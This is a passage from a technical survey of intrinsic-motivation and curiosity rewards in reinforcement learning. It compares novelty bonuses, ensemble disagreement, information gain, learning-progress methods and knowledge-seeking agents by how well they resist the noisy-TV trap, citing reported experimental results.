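Burda and colleagues also noticed a behavior they called "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept returning to danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the imitator's error high. If so, the reward was measuring rarity correctly, and the agent kept returning to these moments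 because few of its past screens looked like them.

The bonus also gave the agent little help with long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The agent therefore has to save keys for those two instead of opening others that would reward it immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to encourage saving keys, which the agent did only rarely and by chance.

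A recent successor, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), changes the target so that its output for each screen is a random draw from a normal distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. This is meant to make the bonus more consistent and to allow a mathematical analysis of how it shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but in practice a neural network produces them, so similar states may get similar distributions. The change addresses the size of the bonus, whereas *Self-supervised network distillation* tries to keep the signal from fading as the imitator improves.

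### Novelty within a single attempt

A bonus that fades over the whole of training also gives the agent no reason to return to a familiar corridor, even if the rooms beyond it are unexplored. Episodic novelty avoids this by comparing each state only with earlier states from the current attempt, or episode. The program clears its record of visited states at the start of each episode, so the corridor earns a bonus again the first time the agent passes through.

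Savinov and colleagues reward observations that take many steps to reach from earlier ones. They train a network to judge whether two observations lie within a set number of steps of each other. At each step, the program uses this network to compare the current observation with those in memory, and gives a larger bonus if it seems hard to reach from all of them. It adds the observation to memory only when the bonus passes a threshold. If it added every observation, each one would be a single step from the last entry, and none would count as new.

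By this measure, changing the channel earns little reward, because every channel is one press from the one before. Firing a gun at a wall, which had trapped the inverse-dynamics agent in these mazes, also earns little. With no task reward, the agent with episodic novelty scored 475 for maze coverage, about two and a half times as much as the agent with no reward of any kind. When the goal was far from the start, the agent with episodic novelty averaged 24.7 points, or 40.5 if the network kept training alongside it, compared with 11.2 for the agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity.

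The protection depends on the network correctly classifying a new picture as only one step away. It learns to do this from examples of what the agent has encountered.

Badia and colleagues combined both kinds of novelty in an agent called Never Give Up. The episodic part stores inverse-dynamics features of every observation in the current attempt and uses the nearest stored neighbours to estimate a visit count, N. It gives a reward of roughly 1/√N, as in the theory for small problems. The agent multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5. Random network distillation supplies the factor, which is higher for states that are rare over the whole of training.

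In the Random Disco Maze, this agent explored each branch as far as it could before turning back. When Badia and colleagues replaced the learned features with random ones, it only moved back and forth, like the agent with random network distillation. Exploration therefore depended on the learned features. But the wall colours changed regardless of what the agent did. Inverse-dynamics features handle this kind of noise best, and the experiment did not test noise that the agent triggers itself.

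Never Give Up was also the first agent to score in Pitfall! without human demonstrations or similar help, averaging 8,400 points. It explored about 46 rooms per attempt and had to cross 14 before its first reward. A simpler version averaged 15,200 points without the factor from random network distillation and 9,400 with it, although both figures come from three runs that varied widely. One explanation Badia and colleagues offer is that the on-screen clock changes the image slightly with every tick, so a room the agent already knows can keep looking new.

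Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, replace the yes-or-no judgement of reachability with an estimate of distance. Their network learns from the agent's own paths how hard it is to get from state x to state y:

d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

Here p(y | x) is the discounted probability of being in y at a later time, starting from x, and p(y | y) is the same probability starting from y. The distance is zero when x and y are the same state and grows as y becomes harder to reach from x. The bonus is the distance from the nearest state in the current attempt's memory, so returning to a remembered state earns no bonus.

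Jiang and colleagues tested their distance-based bonus in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose layout changes with every attempt. Random network distillation was almost useless, perhaps because experience of old layouts is little help in judging what is new in the current one. They then added random noise to every observation, so that no two were identical. NovelD, a strong method that rewards only the first visit to a state in each attempt, failed completely because every observation looked like a first visit. Methods that compare states by similarity still worked reasonably well, and the distance-based bonus did best.

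However, distance can be a poor guide to what is worth learning. An agent would get more reward from a long empty corridor than from a book at its feet.

### Beyond Montezuma's Revenge

Many of these methods became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge, often with different learning algorithms and amounts of training. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared pseudo-counts, inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of training, with each bonus tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. The baseline was an agent that explored only by taking an occasional random action.

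The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge. The agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, while random actions did poorly. The 2016 pseudo-count reached about 5,000 and matched the newer methods.

That success did not carry over to other games with rare rewards. On five of the six hard games, agents with bonuses did no better than agents that occasionally acted at random, and in Gravitar they did much worse. Taïga and colleagues suspect that earlier progress on these games came from better learning algorithms, not from the bonuses.

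On easier games, the bonuses tended to hurt performance. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game but one, while random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity only matched random actions.

The comparison puts random network distillation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus, without the other techniques in Burda and colleagues' agent, and trained for about a tenth as many frames. But Burda and colleagues' results also show little gain in three of six games. Pseudo-counts looked better in an earlier test by Bellemare and colleagues across 60 Atari games. Their learning algorithm failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

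A bonus that never fades can be especially harmful when the task already gives plenty of feedback. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, Badia and colleagues' underlying learning algorithm averaged 20.9, but a single-policy version of Never Give Up, which adds such a bonus, averaged −9.4.

To fix this, Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on curiosity, and played the final games with the policy whose weight was zero. That brought the Pong score back to 19.6, but in Breakout the agent with 32 policies averaged 533 points, compared with 838 for the underlying algorithm. The researchers suspect that what the shared network learned from the curiosity reward still interfered with the policy that played only for points.

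## Can an agent be paid only for what it can learn?

Prediction error comes from both noise and the agent's ignorance, and a novelty bonus doesn't measure learning. Several curiosity rewards are designed to depend only on the part of the error that more data would remove. The agent can't observe that part directly, so each method estimates it from something the agent can compute, such as how much several models disagree or how quickly one model improves.

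### A committee of predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, gave the agent five world models instead of one. All five predict the features of the next screen, but each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_i = average over k of ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

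Here fₖ is the prediction of model k, and f̄ is the average of all five predictions. Where the agent has little data, the models' predictions differ and the reward is high. With enough data, the models converge on the same prediction, even if it keeps turning out wrong.

Suppose the five models predict the throw of a fair die. After ten throws they might guess 2.9, 3.1, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.1, with a variance of about 0.2. After thousands of throws they all guess close to 3.5 and the variance is almost zero, although the squared error of each guess still averages 2.9. Likewise, on the ten-channel television, all five models learn to predict the same blurred average of the ten pictures.

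The formula doesn't use the next screen, so the agent can compute the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this property to train a robot arm by following the reward's gradient directly, without reinforcement learning. The arm interacted with unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. The two trained arms differed in both reward and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

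In a replica of the maze with the television, the ensemble did about as well as prediction-error curiosity when there was no television and better when there was one. Another group, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), later tested the ensemble in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, giving agents an action that triggers noise. The ensemble worked in small grid worlds, where the noise was random numbers covering half the view, but failed on the random photographs in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. In Mario it did even worse with random pixels. They suggest that the estimate fails when the trap contains very many new states. The five models agree on the average outcome only after enough shared experience, and endless new pictures delay that agreement.

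Ensembles also need a lot of computing resources. In the comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters and a single world model had 2.65 million. Jarrett and colleagues say that the models often converge on the same outputs too early, which would end the reward before the agent has learned anything. The method is still used, though. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies it to autonomous driving and measures disagreement over the compressed state inside one shared world model.

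### The change in belief

Information gain can also be estimated directly. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used a Bayesian neural network as the world model. An ordinary network stores one number for each weight. A Bayesian one stores a mean and a standard deviation, so it also represents how uncertain each weight is. The reward is the information gained about the weights:

r_i = D_KL(belief after the observation ‖ belief before it)

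Suppose an observation shifts the mean of one weight by 0.1 and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. If the standard deviation is 1, the shift yields about 0.007 bits of information. If it is 0.1, the same shift yields about 0.72 bits, because the old value was less uncertain. Once the network has learned the television's odds well, another press barely moves any weight.

Computing the exact new belief is intractable for a large network. Houthooft and colleagues therefore treat each weight as an independent normal variable and take a single step towards the updated belief. They also divide each result by a running median, so the agent gets a larger reward for a step that was more informative than recent ones.

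They tested the method on simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In one, a running robot earned a point only after it moved five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goals, while agents with the information bonus did far better. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) repeated the comparison and got the same result. It also improved exploration considerably on all three tasks by replacing the Bayesian network with one that models its uncertainty more accurately, so how well the bonus works depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate.

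Measuring how much a model's belief about its weights changes is slow, because every reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network, as *VASE* (2019) notes. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, avoid this by measuring the change in the model's belief about its current hidden state instead. In small T-shaped mazes, their agents resisted noise that trapped prediction-error agents. But this method rewards information about the present situation, which is different from learning how the world works. If the hidden state recorded which TV channel was showing, every press of the remote would provide such information, so the protection depends on the hidden state leaving the noise out.

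### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep prediction error and subtract an estimate of the noise. Their aleatoric mapping agent has a network with two outputs, a prediction μ of the next screen and a variance σ² for each pixel. The reward is:

r_i = ‖xₜ₊₁ − μ‖² − η · (sum of all σ²)

The weight η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. To learn the variances, the network minimises this quantity for each pixel:

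error² / σ² + λ · log σ²

A large variance shrinks the first term but raises the second. With λ = 1, their sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. For the die, σ² settles at about 2.9, which is the average squared error, and the reward averages zero.

The method's weakness is that σ² fits whatever error remains, whether it comes from noise or from something the agent has not yet learned. If the variance adjusts faster than the prediction improves, the agent stops being rewarded for something it could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate the two sources of error, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory. This unreliability is a serious limit because the method is meant to send agents there.

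In grid worlds, the noise action hardly affected the aleatoric agent, but it stopped both raw prediction error and random network distillation from exploring well. In Mario and Space Invaders, the aleatoric agent did best of those tested when there was noise, but without noise it did worse than random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features.

The settings matter a lot. In one set of grid-world runs with η = 1, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states found from 100 to 85 without a television and from 92 to 5 with one. A designer who tuned the agent without a television would hardly have noticed the problem.

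### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues illustrate their method with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss. But if they know the rules, they can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't infer this, and still has something to learn from betting again.

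Their agent does something similar with three networks.

1. A generator looks at the current screen, the action and the actual next screen, and produces a list of numbers z, the hindsight.
2. A reconstructor predicts the next screen from the current screen, the action and z.
3. A critic estimates how much z reveals about the current screen and the action.

The reward adds the last two results, with a weight w on the first:

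r_i = w · (reconstruction error) + (information z carries about the screen and action)

Without the second term, z could copy the next screen. The reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the reward would vanish before the agent had learned anything. The second term penalizes z for recording anything but pure chance. The television's channel is drawn at random and has nothing to do with the state of the room or the button, so z can record it without penalty. The view behind a door depends on which door the agent opened, so recording it would be penalized, and the agent is rewarded until the reconstructor has learned it.

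Jarrett and colleagues proved that, if w is large enough, this reward is never smaller than the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The reward also reaches zero once the networks are perfect, provided they can represent the right answer.

The experiments compared BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error agent, with a version that had hindsight added. In a small maze where doing nothing triggered noise on the screen, the original agent did nothing endlessly, while the hindsight version explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the original agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. These differences are large but come from three runs per condition. In a wider test on ten hard Atari games, hindsight helped in most cases, but each game had only one run.

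### Paying for improvement

Learning progress, Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991, needs no separate estimate of the noise. The agent earns the amount by which its surprisal falls:

r_i = (surprisal before learning) − (surprisal after learning)

In the house with twenty rooms and a television, paying for the fall in surprisal from one visit to the next gives a very different balance from paying for surprisal itself:

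| Visit or press | Room: surprisal | Room: progress | Television: surprisal | Television: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 2 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.5 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 10th | 0.008 | 0.004 | 3.32 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for what its model learns gets a total of 4 bits from a room. It gets nothing from a television if the model already has the correct channel probabilities, however often the agent presses the button. If the model initially gives channel one a 91% probability, the agent gets about 2.67 bits in total while the model learns the true probabilities, and then no further reward for staying.

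Real agents have to estimate this fall from a few observations. They can overestimate it if they train the model on the latest observation and then measure how much better it predicts that same observation. Suppose a program tallies the channels, and each has come up ten times in 100 presses. One more press raises the estimate for the channel that appears from 10/100 to 11/101, which counts as 0.12 bits of progress even though the old estimate was already right. This false progress shrinks as the tally grows, but a neural network with a fixed step size keeps producing it because every update pulls the prediction towards the latest picture.

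*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) used a more scalable progress reward in a 3D environment with other moving agents. The paper reports that this reward produced much better world models than either random network distillation or ensemble disagreement.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues estimate progress with two networks, a dynamics model, which is an ordinary world model, and an error model, which predicts how large the dynamics model's error used to be.

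1. The agent acts, and the program records ε, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. The program puts this error in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments.
3. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the agent's stored experience. The error model trains on the queue, whose errors came from the dynamics model before its latest update.
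4. The agent receives the difference between the error model's prediction g and the current error:

r_i = g(o, a) − ε

Here o is the observation before the action and a is the action. If the earlier dynamics model has a squared error of 0.40 and the current one has 0.20, the reward is log 0.40 − log 0.20, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. When the agent watches a screen of static, the two errors are about the same, so the rewards average about zero. The program computes ε before the dynamics model trains on the new observation, which avoids the false progress in the shortcut above.

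Because of the logarithm, cutting the error from 0.004 to 0.002 also gives a reward of 0.69. The reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls, so a small reduction in error can be rewarded as much as a large one.

Hou and colleagues prove a theorem linking the reward to information gain. They assume that the noise is independent and normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, and that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error. Under these assumptions, an idealised version of the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant. This idealised reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and under one further condition the reverse also holds.

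Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem proves only a lower bound. This rules out a small reward for a large gain but still allows a large reward for a small gain, which is the error that matters with a noisy television. The assumption about noise also fits this case poorly, because a noisy television makes one part of the world much noisier than the rest. Hou and colleagues concede that the theorems are hard to analyse without this assumption, and they rely on experiments to show that the method works more widely.

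### Mazes, a car in a valley and Atari

The first experiment compared how quickly the rewards distinguish random outcomes from ones the agent has not yet learned to predict. One kind of handwritten digit always led to the same image, and another led to a random one. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With the aleatoric agent, this took about 400 steps. Until then, its rewards for the two kinds differed, and an agent following them would have favoured the noise.

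The second was a 3D maze of three rooms and 2,176 states, which Hou and colleagues ran with ten random seeds and no task reward. Learning Progress Monitoring was the best method in both noisy conditions. It reached 1,434 states with a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, and 1,340 when doing nothing replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, the distance-based novelty bonus of Jiang and colleagues came first with 1,276 states, and the published averages imply that Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269. It therefore covered more of the maze with the noisy wall than without it, which suggests that differences of about a hundred states between conditions may not be due to the noise.

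The clearest comparison is in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car in a valley and the measure is how many of 100 combinations of position and speed it visits. In the noisy version, an extra control can freeze the car and replace the observation with random numbers.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
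| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance-based novelty | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but the ensemble explored considerably more without it. With noise, the two differ by six percentage points over five runs, which is too little to say which explores more, because the results for Learning Progress Monitoring had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The collapse of inverse-dynamics features is much larger than this uncertainty, and it is what one would expect when the agent triggers the noise itself.

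Hou and colleagues tested their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, on three Atari games, each with and without an action that shows random photographs. It scored highest in four of the six cases. The photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. A rival novelty method scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs but scored zero with them. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least 40 million.

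### Estimating what is left to learn

Two papers from 2026 test how well progress can be measured at all. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, used a grid in which half the cells show fixed patterns and the other half show new random pixels on every visit. They measured each world model's final error on the fixed half, so lower is better:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
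| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| No curiosity, random movement | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

One-step progress is a shortcut that compares the error on an observation before and after training on it. It did much better than raw error but worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to noise, because each estimate relies on a single observation.

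Their own reward comes from adding up the improvement on everything the agent has visited. Over the whole of training, most terms in that sum cancel. Each visit then contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error that will remain at the end:

r_i = (current error) − (predicted final error)

A second network, the critic, learns to predict the final error from the errors that remain after each update. This method rewards the agent for what the model still has to learn, unlike Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards what it has just learned. On the random cells, the critic's prediction came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps, long before the world model had learned the fixed patterns.

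If the critic's estimate of the noise is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and collects more data to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high doesn't get corrected this way, because the agent leaves. This could happen with a subject that takes long study before any error falls, such as an unknown script. The error would barely change with each update, so the critic would treat that error as noise. Rewards for recent progress have the same problem, and tests on a grid of simple patterns can't show how much it matters.

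Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, measured progress without retraining the world model. They used a sequence model already trained on many similar environments, whose predictions improve as it receives more observations from the current environment. The reward for an observation is how much better the model predicts everything that follows with that observation in its input than with it masked.

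They proved that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain in every environment. One obstacle is that seeing the agent's current position helps predict its next one, even if the agent learns nothing from it about how the world works. This obstacle disappears when the agent runs a series of separate experiments, each with a result that depends only on the experiment chosen. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer.

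One test used the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the ordinary game, an agent rewarded for surprisal did about as well as agents rewarded for progress. Elmoznino and colleagues then made the feedback unreliable by choosing one colour in each game and replacing it at random wherever the agent guessed it. The surprisal agent did worse than random guessing, while the progress agents still did well. This setting favours the method, because the predictor had trained on the same kind of game. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that its predictions can get worse when a curious agent collects data unlike the predictor's training data, which came from random play.

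### When progress goes backwards

A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, and the world can change so that old predictions fail. In both cases the error rises and learning progress becomes negative. An agent rewarded for signed progress is then penalised for returning to what it needs to practise.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the size of the change in either direction:

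r_i = | earlier error − current error |

Chartouny and colleagues draw on machine-learning results and on studies of people, who explore more after a task suddenly changes. *CURIOUS* (2018) had already used absolute progress in an agent that chooses which group of tasks to practise. It steered the agent away from impossible tasks and back to tasks it was forgetting, for example after a sensor failed. Chartouny and colleagues also point out that researchers have no standard formula for progress. Some measure prediction error, while others measure the percentage of correct answers, the agent's competence or the precision of its model.

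However, rewarding the absolute value of progress brings back part of the noise problem. When a model has fully learned a fair die, its average squared error over ten throws typically differs from its average over the next ten by about 0.9 through luck alone. Signed progress is positive as often as it is negative, so it cancels out over time, but absolute progress keeps giving the agent a reward of about 0.9 per comparison indefinitely. Averaging over 1,000 throws at a time reduces this reward to about 0.09, but the agent then needs 2,000 throws before it can tell whether it is learning or forgetting.

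## Does greater capability cure noise-seeking?

Some of the failures described so far arise because curious agents have limited data, memory and computing power. Theorists have also studied ideal agents without these limits, which update their beliefs perfectly and plan with unlimited computing power. Some of these agents still choose to watch static rather than explore an unfamiliar maze.

### Three ideal agents

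*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced an idealised agent whose only goal is to learn which environment it is in. Orseau proposed it as an alternative to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect reward-maximiser. AIXI needs someone to supply its rewards, and it can get stuck in poor behaviour because it stops exploring too soon.

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of possible environments. Each environment ν has a weight w(ν), the probability the agent gives to being in it. The probability of the next observation e is the weighted average of what the environments on the list predict:

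ξ(e) = sum over all ν of w(ν) · ν(e)

After each observation, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). Environments that predicted the observation well gain weight, and the weights of those that ruled it out drop to zero.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, describes three versions of the agent, which differ only in their utility, the quantity they try to maximise:

- Square agent: u = −ξ(e)
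- Shannon agent: u = −log ξ(e)
- Kullback–Leibler agent: u = (entropy of the weights before e) − (entropy of the weights after e)

The Shannon agent's utility is surprisal. The Square agent's utility also rises as observations get less likely, but it never exceeds zero. The Kullback–Leibler agent gains utility when it becomes more certain which environment it is in. Its expected gain, under its own predictions, equals the information gain, which is the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones.

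The die from earlier shows the difference. It is equally likely to be fair or rigged to always land on six, so before the first throw the agent assigns a probability of 7/12 to six and 1/12 to each of the other faces. If it lands on three, the die must be fair.

| Agent | Expected utility of the first throw | Expected utility of the next throw, after a three |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.375 | −0.167 |
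| Shannon | 1.95 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.65 bits | 0 bits |

After the die lands on three, there is nothing left to learn from it. Yet the Square and Shannon agents value the next throw more than they valued the first, because a fair die is harder to predict than one that may be rigged.

The Shannon agent's average utility is the entropy of ξ, which combines the agent's uncertainty about its environment with the randomness inside each environment. If every environment on the list is deterministic, an observation can surprise the agent only when the remaining environments predict different observations, so seeking surprise is a good way to learn. If the list includes random environments, the utilities of the Square and Shannon agents do not distinguish surprise caused by uncertainty from surprise caused by randomness.

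An agent that seeks entropy can choose an uninformative action even without random observations. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two possible worlds, either of which may end before the agent observes anything. One action produces an observation that identifies the world, but only 10% of the time. Another produces the same observation in both worlds 50% of the time. If the agent counts only the observations that arrive, the informative action scores 0.43 bits of entropy and the uninformative one scores 0.5, so the agent picks the uninformative one. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one fixes this.

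### What the proofs guarantee

Orseau proved that the Square and Shannon agents are asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments, meaning that the value of their behaviour, measured by their own utility, approaches the best possible value over time.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined the Kullback–Leibler agent for random environments in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* and proved several results about it. The most ambitious version lists every environment, random or not, that a computer program can simulate. Its starting weights come from Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

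They showed that the Kullback–Leibler agent does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent with Solomonoff's prior generally can't do this, because it learns how well its own policy works but may never find out what other actions would have done. The Kullback–Leibler agent also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, which would cut it off from most of what it could still learn.

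The optimality results concern the long run and don't limit how long an agent can take to become optimal. Aslanides also warns against reading too much into asymptotic optimality, because once an agent is in an inescapable trap, every policy counts as optimal, since none can do better than any other.

### Hooked on noise

AIXIjs is a program that runs small versions of these agents in a web browser. The experiments used a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, typically with 200 steps per run and 50 runs per agent. The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision.

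In the "Hooked on noise" experiment, Aslanides put a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produced observations drawn at random from a set so large that each one was less likely than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and stayed with the noise, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored the maze normally. Aslanides designed the tile to trap agents that seek entropy, so the experiment confirms the theory but does not show how common such traps are.

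The agents also ran in the same maze without a noisy tile. It had one dispenser, which gave a reward on 75% of the steps an agent spent on it. Aslanides gave the agents one of two lists. With the narrow list, they knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser. With the broad list, they had to learn what was on every tile. The table gives the share of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, with one standard deviation.

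| Agent | Narrow list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

With the narrow list, the agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The only thing it still can't predict is whether the dispenser will give a reward on the next step, an outcome with about 0.81 bits of entropy. The Square and Shannon agents therefore stay at the dispenser. The Kullback–Leibler agent now values all actions equally and moves at random, which explains at least part of its lead.

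With the broad list of environments, finding the dispenser gives the Kullback–Leibler agent no information about the unvisited tiles, so it keeps exploring. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, conclude from these experiments that intrinsic motivation depends heavily on the list of environments the agent considers.

The gap between the Square and Shannon agents on the broad list probably comes from the planning method, which requires a known upper bound on utility. Surprisal has no upper bound, and Aslanides suggests that the Shannon agent therefore seeks observations whose probability is close to zero.

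With the narrow list, the Square and Shannon agents also collected more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward, even though all three had the same starting beliefs and planning method. Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward-maximiser's poor result. But the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward, so the other two agents benefited from a similar coincidence to the curious agent in Bank Heist.

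### The hundredth press

The ten-channel television shows how much surprisal and information can differ. Suppose the agent knows that the button picks a channel at random, but doesn't know that all ten are equally likely. By the 100th press, the agent has a good estimate of how often each channel comes up and has little left to learn, but a press still carries about 3.32 bits of surprisal.

Very little of this is information. Ten channels have nine unknown frequencies, since the tenth is whatever remains, and the information in the nth press is approximately

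9 / (2n · ln 2) ≈ 6.5 / n bits

The 100th press therefore carries about 0.065 bits of information, or 2% of its surprisal, and the 1,000th carries about 0.0065 bits. Over the second hundred presses, an agent rewarded for surprisal collects about 332 bits, compared with about 4.5 for an agent rewarded for information.

As the information-seeker keeps pressing, it learns less from each press and will walk farther to find something else. An observation that provides one bit of information is worth about 15 presses to it at the 100th press and about 154 at the 1,000th. To the surprise-seeker, one bit is always worth less than a third of a press.

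### What "more capable" could mean

The effect of greater capability on noise-seeking depends on whether the agent gets better at maximising its reward, predicting the world, or estimating how much it will learn.

A surprise-seeking agent reaches the noise sooner if it plans better. Suppose it enters a new room where the first look gives 4 bits of surprise, the second 2, the third 1, and so on. The only other source of surprise is the television, five steps away. An agent that plans five steps ahead never leaves for the television, because its plan ends before the first press. An agent that plans six steps ahead leaves after two looks, and one that plans seven or more leaves after one.

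A larger network does not by itself change what the agent is rewarded for. In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks in six sizes, from 48 to 576 hidden units. At each step, a network chose one of four options whose rewards drifted over time. The researchers fitted a choice model to the networks' behaviour, including a term for preferring options with more uncertain rewards.

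Only the largest networks clearly showed this preference, and they also made fewer random choices. On average, they did better than the smallest networks, but the evidence for a real improvement was inconclusive.

In this task, checking an uncertain option could increase a network's reward, so the larger networks had learned to explore in ways that raised their reward. They received no curiosity bonus, and the task had no source of endless noise. The experiment therefore suggests that capacity can make exploration more purposeful, but it doesn't test whether a larger network would avoid endless noise when a curiosity bonus rewards watching it.

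More accurate prediction removes some noise, the kind that looks random only because the world model is too weak. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the output of simple random-number generators. One generator has 65,536 possible internal states and outputs a single bit at a time, so its output looks like a series of coin tosses. By the 256th bit, a transformer guessed correctly 95% of the time. If its probabilities are accurate, the average surprisal fell from 1 bit to at most 0.29 bits.

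However good a model is, its average surprisal at a fair coin flip cannot fall below 1 bit. So as the world model improves, real noise makes up a growing share of the remaining surprise. In AIXIjs, for example, once the agents had learned everything else about the maze, the dispenser's output was the only surprise left. A better world model can therefore make real noise the most attractive target for an agent rewarded for surprise.

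Longer training doesn't remove this noise either, as Bhaskara and Wang's results for raw prediction error show.

Greater capability does not by itself cure noise-seeking. It helps an agent whose objective is information, but it makes a surprise-seeker better at finding and exploiting noise. Only the ability to estimate information gain removes the attraction of real noise, and only if the agent is rewarded for that estimate. A surprise-seeker could know exactly how little it can learn from the television and still keep pressing the button, because its reward does not depend on learning.

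### Randomness made by a computer

Even an agent with the right objective has limited time to compute, which matters because randomness depends partly on the observer. For example, a pseudo-random generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random, but anyone who knows the program and the seed can predict the sequence perfectly.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split the content of data into two parts. They consider every program that can predict the data within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimises

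(length of the program) + (average surprisal of the data under that program)

The average surprisal measures what remains random to an observer with this time limit. The length of the program measures how much structure the observer can learn, called epiplexity.

They then prove that a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness, produces almost no structure that an observer limited to efficient programs can learn. If such a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, that observer faces almost a million bits of apparent randomness, while one with unlimited time faces at most 256 bits of uncertainty. No one has proven that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on their existence.

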